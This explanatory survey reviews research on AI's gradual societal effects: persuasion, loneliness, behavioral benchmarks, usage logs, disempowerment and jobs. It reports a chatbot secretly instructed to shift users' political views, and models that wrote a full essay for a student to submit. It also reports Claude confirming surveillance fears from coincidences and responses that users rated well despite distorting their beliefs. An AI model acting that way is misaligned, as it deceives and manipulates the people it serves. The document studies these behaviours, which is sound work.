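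- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

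Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shift was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that many people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

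The messages also had little effect on the people who received them. After adjusting for how many people the chatbot had reached, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about rent is probably a weak form of persuasion.

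Timing may explain some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden messages were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. That estimate is less reliable because people's own choices determined who was in the group, but it suggests that some of the effect had worn off before the final survey.

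The trial also can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. The plausible range for the 1-point shift runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, and half a point can be enough to change a result. They expect smaller effects on better-known issues, where people's views are harder to change. But a determined company might get larger effects by training its model to persuade, instead of only giving it instructions, or by letting it argue more forcefully.

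More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Even in this trial, users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Outside auditors could also look for such a change by sending a chatbot the same questions over time. A developer could run this kind of trial on its own product, but OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its Tracked Categories, so it no longer has a threshold that the result could cross.

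### Loneliness after four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study emotional effects in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use of it.

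Participants who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The differences were at most 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. They also come from an analysis that adjusts for time spent chatting, which makes them harder to interpret because the voices led people to chat for longer.

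OpenAI's companion report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that people who began with high emotional dependence apparently improved more over four weeks with the expressive voice than with text, although one might expect a warmer-sounding voice to make dependence worse.

The most widely feared result was that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But the study randomly assigned only voices and topics. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so the study can't show whether chatting made people lonelier or lonely people chatted more.

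The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became a little less lonely over the month and spent a little less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. An earlier week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), included a control group. Participants who talked with an AI companion felt less lonely right afterward, and their loneliness also declined from day to day. The control group's loneliness did too, so the companion probably didn't cause the day-to-day decline.

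The MIT and OpenAI trial therefore compared some versions of a chatbot with others over a month. Anyone who uses it to predict a lonelier society has to assume that the differences would keep growing and that chatbots are worse than whatever people would otherwise do. The trial also did not measure spillovers, such as loneliness among users' friends who get fewer calls from them.

### Longer studies, with weaker comparisons

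Another month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to make an AI either seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions. It brought no lasting improvement in loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being. A single-session study would have shown the mood benefit but not its decline.

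*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two more trials. In one, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. In the other, a six-week trial, students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who weren't. These findings are compatible, because an AI companion could be better than nothing and worse than a friend. Its effect on a society would then depend on which of the two it replaces.

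Researchers have had to give up random assignment to follow people for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. The study used a statistical correction for the 63 percent who didn't return, but it can't rule out that people whose lives were getting worse relied more on the chatbot.

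Evidence about skills and reasoning has similar gaps. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites an observational study of doctors' colonoscopy skills after they had worked with AI, and a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into thinking. It also cites research showing that AI without guardrails can harm learning in high school mathematics. These findings raise concerns about particular skills, but workers' reports of thinking less don't measure how well they reason.

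### Scoring the model instead of the person

Trials with people are slow, so some researchers test only how the model behaves. ImpactBench, from a team led by the MIT Media Lab, is one of the largest attempts. It combines 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing something a model might do in a conversation. Of these, 460 describe desirable behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behavior, such as claiming to love the user.

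Suppose a metric tests for a desirable behavior, such as helping people make their own decisions. A language model writes a scenario in which a student can't choose between a design course and a programming course. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the student and asks the model under test to choose. The simulated student follows a loose plan, which might be to mention a deadline in its third message and then press harder for an answer. After at most six exchanges, a separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred.

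Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes 48,540 conversations across the ten models tested. The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the harmful behavior 16.3 percent of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. After some pressure, the model wrote a complete essay "ready to paste in".

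*ImpactBench* publishes its results as "nutrition labels" with letter grades, which summarize how a model treated simulated users who were trying to make it fail. A parent could easily misread a D-minus for promoting learning as a finding that children learn less with that model. When the project's experts rated a sample of conversations, they judged that the simulated user had applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of them. The failure rates therefore don't show how often real users encounter these behaviors, just as a survey experiment doesn't show how often voters argue with chatbots.

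The automatic grading is reasonably consistent, but some of the behaviors are hard to judge. In a review by 19 outside experts, the grading model agreed with the majority in 83 percent of cases. On the four metrics that several experts judged, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the metric. They disagreed most about whether a model was supporting a learner properly. In 20 of 33 assessments, experts said the example conversations were good tests of a metric.

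Another reason for caution is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second to another version of GPT-5.6. The same results from an unrelated judge would be more convincing, although the ranking doesn't prove that Luna favored itself or the other version.

The most important gap is that nobody has shown that people who use a high-scoring model become more independent, less lonely or better at learning than people who use a low-scoring one. Contributors have to justify a new metric with published research or established expertise, so there is some reason to think that each behavior matters. But *ImpactBench* calls its scores "behavioral proxies" and leaves their connection to people's lives to future research. The steering study comes closest to testing that connection, because it changed how much an AI sought a relationship and then measured the effect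 on people, but it covered only one kind of behavior for a month.

For now, the scores are most useful to developers. If a new version of a model starts telling teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, the company can find out and fix it before release, without waiting for a study of teenagers. That makes the test worth running even if nobody knows how much harm the behavior does. But the metrics mostly concern individual users, and the project lists democratic participation and the political information environment among areas it could cover later.

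### Longer conversations and field tests

ImpactBench uses conversations of several turns partly because Ibrahim and colleagues proposed interactive evaluations in 2025. According to *ImpactBench*, they argued that some behaviors become worrying only through repetition and others appear only after several exchanges. Ibrahim and another group have since published a multi-turn test of how much chatbots act like humans. Six exchanges are still very few compared with the months over which someone might come to depend on an assistant, and *ImpactBench* acknowledges that its simulations can't represent dependence or the loss of skills.

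Other researchers want more observation of real use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's immediate output from its "second-order effects", the longer-term consequences of people using it. A benchmark that tests whether a summary is accurate can't show whether employees who rely on such summaries stop reading the original documents. The paper recommends that evaluators first agree with the people affected on what they are trying to change and what would otherwise happen. Evaluators would then combine attempts to make the system fail with field tests of how often it fails in regular use. As a position paper, it argues for collecting this evidence but doesn't present any.

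The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, has a more detailed plan. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would report when they corrected an answer, worked around the system or gave up on it. A scripted program would attempt the same tasks, so that researchers could see where automated tests give misleading results. A transport company might learn which customer messages AI can send by itself and which a dispatcher should check.

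FRAME also aims to repeat its studies over time to detect changes in how people find information, use language and defer to AI. But it was still building the sandbox when it published the plan, which contains no results. The panels would also do assigned tasks in recreated workplaces. This protects companies' private data, but FRAME, like the survey experiments, would then decide in advance what people use AI for. The hidden-persuasion trial, which has produced data, is closer to a field test in this respect. Its participants could talk about whatever they liked, though they had to hold at least ten conversations a week to get paid.

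### From one step to a total

An estimate of how a campaign with a very persuasive chatbot would affect a country of 10 million voters would have to extrapolate from the persuasion results. It might assume that a conversation wins over 20 of every 100 people who have it, close to the 21-point shift on basic income. It might also assume that 14 percent of the effect remains by election day, the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after 5 to 10 months.

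| | 1 percent of voters reached | 50 percent reached |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Voters won over at first | 20,000 | 1 million |
| Voters still won over on election day | 2,800 | 140,000 |

To switch the 50,000 votes that could decide a very close race, the campaign would have to reach about 18 percent of voters with its chatbot. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people it reaches, but a survey experiment sets that number in advance by paying every participant to talk to the chatbot.

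The calculation is only an illustration because it combines results from different issues, countries and models, and treats support for a policy as if it were a vote. It also leaves out the opposing campaign. If both sides had equally persuasive chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out.

The experiments are more useful for explaining how persuasion works and for limiting claims about particular short-run effects. In the hidden-persuasion trial, for instance, the largest plausible effect was about 0.07 standard deviations. Anyone who says that a few weeks of subtle hints from a chatbot will transform people's views on an issue like basic income has to explain why this trial found so little. The loneliness trials don't support a similar limit for chatbots in general, because the largest of them had no comparison group without a chatbot.

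Some changes to a society wouldn't appear in such a total even if researchers measured every step correctly. Suppose rival chatbots argued so evenly that no votes changed, but most voters now got their political arguments from models made by three companies. Researchers could correctly measure a net effect of zero in every persuasion experiment, even though the country had become much more dependent on those companies for its public debate.

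## Tracking real use and the labor market

Experiments that pay people to argue with a chatbot don't show how many would do so unpaid. AI companies can learn this from their records of what people ask, and some now publish statistics from those records. Outside researchers look for effects of AI in public posts and employment data. Observing real use avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but lacks random assignment, so it is much better at detecting a change than at explaining it.

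### How companies summarize chats that nobody reads

Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans, so companies have good reason to keep staff from browsing the conversations. Staff also couldn't read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to have its own models read them instead.

Suppose someone asks Claude for help with a resignation letter. A model extracts a few attributes of the conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details. A program then groups the conversation with similar ones. A model gives each group a title and a short summary, and sorts the groups into a hierarchy from broad headings, such as writing help, to narrow ones. Analysts see the summaries and counts. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and another model removes groups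 whose summaries still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. The system assigned 94 percent to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. It costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. But recognizing a topic is much easier than recognizing that someone has become dependent on a chatbot, so the 94 percent figure doesn't apply to harder judgments. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) questions how well such summaries protect privacy.

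OpenAI has a similar program called Signals. The company says that it classifies messages automatically, publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups, and adds small random errors so that nobody can identify an individual from the figures. People may still read conversations for purposes other than producing these statistics. *OpenAI Reportedly Pays Contractors $50+ an Hour to Review ChatGPT Chats* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes leaked materials suggesting that contractors review some conversations.

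### What the usage indices count

Anthropic published the latest report in its Economic Index in June 2026. Earlier reports each used one week of conversations, but this one samples them continuously. A model sorts each conversation by what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent). Personal use rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends.

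The index also rates how much Claude decides for itself. In the median chat that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a product that carries out longer tasks by itself, the median session that produced one contained a single human request. Counting only finished articles would miss this difference, which matters to anyone worried about people handing over their thinking to AI.

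OpenAI's figures come from a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month between July 2024 and September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the October release file by file.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
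| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything work-related (overlaps with the rows above) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The number of work requests may have risen even though their share fell, as the last row shows. If total requests tripled over the period, for instance, work requests would have nearly doubled. The sample also leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other delegated work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people actively using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that within OpenAI it had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), business users now send large reasoning models three times as many requests as they did seven months ago. So at least some of the apparent decline may be work moving to products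 that the sample doesn't cover.

Signals also leaves out minors, people who deleted their accounts, and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Researchers therefore can't use it to study teenagers or people who gave up ChatGPT because it was bad for them.

Both indices record tasks, but the harms people worry about are outcomes. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6 percent of work requests in the US in early 2026. A manager's question about whether to accept a supplier's offer counts toward that figure regardless of whether the advice was good or whether she followed it.

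Anthropic has tried to measure outcomes more directly by surveying users and linking their answers to how they use Claude. Of about 9,700 people in the linked sample, 68 percent said they learn more with AI, and those who handed over the most work were as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn more. The sample also does not represent workers as a whole. About 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent were women. The survey also could not include people who had never used Claude, even if they had lost work to it, as a translator might.

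Companies also decide which usage data to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to withhold this data even when releasing it would serve the public. Outsiders can reanalyze the published figures, but they can't go back to the conversations to count something the company didn't, such as requests for advice on how to vote.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

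Anthropic did publish one study that looked for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that whole societies could lose influence to AI. *Who's in Charge?* looked for harm on a much smaller scale, in individual conversations.

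They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is scrubland, or pressure him into ranking economic needs above nature when he wouldn't otherwise. Or he might know what he thinks, but ask the AI to write his public comment and submit one that misstates his position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to act on his values.

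A chat log rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" that should have been "severe" still counts as agreement.

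Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that ordinary coincidences proved it. At that rate, there would be about 76,000 such conversations in a hypothetical 100 million a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

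The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written ("it wasn't me"). They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. They think all three figures are probably lower bounds, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

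The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The share rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

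A change in who gives ratings might explain the rise in the share of worrying conversations. For example, of 1,000 rated conversations, 20 might be worrying and 500 might be complaints that the model got something wrong. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 20 worrying conversations make up 2.7 percent of the remaining 750, up from 2 percent. Sharma and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, along with the possibility that users became more willing to confide in Claude, and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

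Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when the log contained signs of a distorted action, which users often regretted. A company that judged its model by user ratings could therefore make this problem worse without noticing.

Even a perfectly graded conversation wouldn't show that someone had lost power over their life. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish one bad evening from a years-long habit. It also has no comparison group, and a person who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have asked a controlling relative or an astrologer. Deference can also be sensible, as it often is with a doctor, if the advice serves the person's own aims.

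Conversely, workers could lose political leverage to automation even if they used chatbots only for recipes and holiday plans. A low rate of worrying conversations is therefore reassuring about one kind of influence on individual users, but it provides little evidence about AI's effects on a country as a whole.

### An early signal on Reddit

People without access to a company's logs can study what users post in public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai et al., 2026) describes a system for tracking the subjects of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Overall, people came to write about ChatGPT as an ordinary consumer product. But posts about using it for mental health support and becoming emotionally attached to it began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

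The system could have detected the rise in emotional engagement as early as October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. This is probably the best example so far of an early warning about a slow effect, and it used public data. But the analysis was retrospective, so the researchers already knew that emotional dependence had become important. Someone watching the forum in 2024 would have seen many subjects rise and fall and would have had to guess which ones mattered.

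Posts are also a poor guide to how common something is. According to a summary, *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5 percent of the forum's complaints about GPT-5, while OpenAI's estimate for ordinary messages was 1.9 percent. The figures don't really conflict, since people who are upset about losing a companion have more reason to post than people who got help with a spreadsheet. The forum can show that a problem exists and is growing among people who post there, but finding out how many users have it takes separate research.

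### Two studies of jobs

Employment is the best measured of the things AI might slowly change in a society. Governments and payroll companies count jobs every month, nearly everyone agrees on what a job is, and the records begin long before ChatGPT. Economists still haven't been able to isolate AI's effect on employment, which suggests that good data aren't enough.

The most discussed US study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They grouped occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then tracked employment by age group using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. From late 2022 onward, employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. Employment among older workers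 in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Their first version, in August 2025, put the relative decline for these young workers at 13 percent, and a revision that November raised it to 16 percent. A relative decline can be larger than the share of jobs lost, because it also counts growth in the comparison group. If employment of young people grew from 100 to 110 in the least exposed jobs and fell from 100 to about 92 in the most exposed, the relative decline would be 16 percent, though only 8 percent of the exposed jobs had disappeared. If graduates who can't find work as programmers take jobs in shops instead, they add to employment in the comparison group, which makes the relative decline larger.

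The estimate accounts for anything that affected a whole company in a given month, such as a lost contract. The result also holds when the researchers leave out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. They found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. They used Anthropic's Economic Index to distinguish the two. So the usage indices have already helped researchers study an outcome that the indices don't measure.

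Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different conclusion in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, then compared changes for workers who took up chatbots with changes for those who didn't. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers did not.

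Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. A later version, which covers the two years after ChatGPT's launch, rules out average effects larger than 2 percent.

The two results can both be right. The studies cover different countries, and the Danish one is mostly about people who already had jobs, while the American one found the harm among people trying to start a career. An employer can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay of existing staff.

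The Danish comparison would miss a fall in pay that hit users and non-users equally. The American study can detect effects on whole occupations, but it also picks up anything else that affected them at the same time. Both are now old by the standards of AI. The second Danish survey took place before companies had tools that could work alone for hours, so it is weak evidence about how those tools are affecting jobs in late 2026.

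### The missing 1.5 million

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

Nobody can count jobs that were never created, so the size of the gap depends on how fast one assumes white-collar employment would have grown. An imaginary sector, for example, had 30 million jobs in 2019 and has 32 million in 2026.

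| Jobs the sector would have added each year | Expected jobs in 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 33.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 400,000 | 32.8 million | 800,000 |
| 300,000 | 32.1 million | 100,000 |

Measuring the trend from 2010, when the US was recovering from a deep recession, may give a faster rate than measuring it from 2005. Either trend would have to be extended through a pandemic that changed where people work and how many retired. The report also contains a figure that doesn't depend on a trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That difference is real and unusual, and it deserves more weight than the 1.5 million figure.

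AI is a doubtful explanation for the start of the decline, though, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganized anything around it. US interest rates had been rising steeply for a year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI could account for more of the decline in later years, as models improved, but a single total for the whole period can't separate early causes from later ones.

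The same objection applies to the payroll study, whose declines also begin in late 2022. The study's adjustment removes shocks that affect everyone at a company, but not one that leads the company to cut junior programmers before junior receptionists, as higher interest rates might. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution looked at how the mix of occupations across the US economy had changed since ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption. That measure is too broad to rule out a serious problem for one age group in a few occupations.

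Employers' accounts fit the idea that hiring has slowed. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic thinks it could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It may be, but few companies have changed their work so thoroughly around AI, and a fast-growing company can hire a smaller share of junior staff without hiring fewer of them.

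These interviews are useful because they suggest a mechanism, which the statistics don't. They are weaker as evidence of the effect's size. The companies were all customers of an AI developer, and a manager who says that AI made a new hire unnecessary is guessing about what would have happened without it. Some managers may also cite AI to avoid admitting that sales were poor.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but the evidence for a large effect on total employment is much weaker. Four years of work have produced only this modest conclusion, even though employment is the outcome with the best data. The main obstacle has been measuring AI use rather than counting jobs. Economists lack a good record of which employers used AI, when they started and how much they used it, so they use an occupation's exposure to AI as a stand-in for its actual use.

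### The records researchers want

The Yale and Brookings team therefore asked the leading AI companies to release comprehensive usage data for businesses as well as individuals. With monthly usage for each employer, an economist could compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and check whether junior hiring fell sooner at the early adopters. This comparison wouldn't capture effects on the whole market, but it would be a far better test of whether AI use or interest rates reduced junior hiring.

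The data companies have released so far are too coarse for that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) invites researchers to match its figures, which cover 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, with other economic indicators. But national figures can't show which employers cut hiring. The companies can make finer links when they want to. For OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, researchers matched business users' messages to the job roles listed in their accounts, and Anthropic linked its survey answers to individual usage.

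Studies of AI conversations have a similar gap. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their grading models so that other developers could measure disempowerment the same way. But only a company with its own conversation logs can run that comparison, and it would have to be willing to publish an unflattering result.

Wider access to usage data would reduce privacy. Humlum and Vestergaard could do their study because Denmark keeps detailed records on its residents and lets approved researchers link them under strict controls. A similar arrangement for chatbots would link people's earnings to what they confide to an AI, and many would reasonably refuse. Counts of requests grouped by employer would reveal much less and might be enough to settle the dispute over jobs.

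## Measuring society's resilience and deciding when to act

Better usage data would help economists work out how AI has already affected jobs. A government also needs to know how much disruption its country could withstand. That depends partly on the country's defenses, which tests of a model don't measure, so some researchers measure the society's resilience instead.

### A report card for Australia

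Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose doing this with indicators that describe a country. They sort the indicators into three parts:

- Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity is what a country can use right after a shock, such as stockpiles of medicine.
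- Adaptive capacity consists of policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training more security staff.

A workshop abstract of *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* called the framework's parts by different names, which were vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential. The full paper includes transformation (a lasting change to a whole system, such as using AI to detect outbreaks) in adaptive capacity.

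To choose indicators, researchers first define resilience and work out how an attack would cause harm. They then look for a measurable proxy for each part. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

| | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | 97.1 percent internet penetration |
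| Coping capacity | 61.1 percent on an index of health supplies, including stockpiles | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| Adaptive capacity | No required screening of synthetic DNA before sale | 15 percent of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

Some of these proxies are weak. The GitHub figure stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most programmers don't work in security. One of the assessments listed for Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents is a B-minus from Claude, which graded the plan against a NATO standard.

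Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the figures into a score. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, so they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They concluded only that the country may have room to improve in areas such as stockpiles and government cybersecurity. They call their choice of indicators "indicative only" and the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment.

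Nobody appears to have checked whether countries that score better on the framework come through AI-related shocks with less damage. Many of Australia's figures come from the Global Health Security Index, whose history shows why this check matters. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries, but both then had high COVID-19 death rates for rich countries. When researchers later adjusted for age and unreported deaths, scores matched outcomes more closely, although the United States remained an exception.

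The Australian exercise also covers only acute harms. Democracy appears in it as a background condition that affects how much harm an attack would do. Gandhi and colleagues leave overreliance on AI, emotional dependence and loss of skills to future work.

Extending the framework to slow effects would take more than new indicators. Coping capacity concerns the aftermath of a shock, which a slow decline does not have. Losing a defense can also be part of the harm. An independent press, for example, helps protect a country against a decline in public debate, but losing that press is part of the decline. A falling score could therefore mean that the country had become more vulnerable, had already been harmed, or both.

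### Who sets the weights

A government would probably still want a single number. A composite index produces one by putting several indicators on a common scale and taking their weighted average. The choice of weights can change which country scores higher, as in this invented example with scores out of 100.

| | Courts | News media | Index with equal weights | Index with news counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
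| Country A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 63 |
| Country B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70 |

Whether news media should count double depends on what people value, so no data can settle it. Averaging also assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness, but excellent courts may be little help to voters who never learn what their government has done.

Berman and colleagues' objection to taxonomies of AI's social impacts applies here too, since whoever sets the weights decides which harms count. Gandhi and colleagues reply that their framework is neither a taxonomy nor an exhaustive list, but they take the criticism seriously and suggest involving affected communities in deciding which risks to include and prioritize.

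This would make the choice of weights fairer, but it wouldn't make the weights correct. If Australians and Brazilians chose different weights, the two countries' scores would no longer be comparable. Publishing every indicator separately, as Gandhi and colleagues did, avoids a misleading total. But a minister with one budget for both courts and public broadcasting still has to decide how much each matters.

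### Asking experts about harms that haven't happened

Indicators describe the present, so researchers often ask experts about harms that haven't happened yet. One structured way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers if they wish. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others.

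For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms.

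If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for the concentration of power and wealth, and 13 percent for false information. They rated all three almost equally severe, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. If these judgments are even roughly right, the shortage of tests for slow effects isn't because experts consider them minor.

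The numbers are not very reliable, though. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1 percent of annual US output, so a change in employment could cause a loss that large without anyone calling it a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and acknowledge that their scale may not treat such harms consistently. They also think experts may find the scale's levels easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social change. Experts who volunteer to rate AI risks may also be more worried about them than other experts are.

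Nobody can fully check these forecasts until 2030, but some forecasts from an older study can already be checked. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI progress surprised the forecasters most. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of that happening by then.

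Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's but didn't beat the program. The program did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Extending the trend might also make a slow effect of AI easy to forecast until the trend changes direction, which is when a government would most need a warning.

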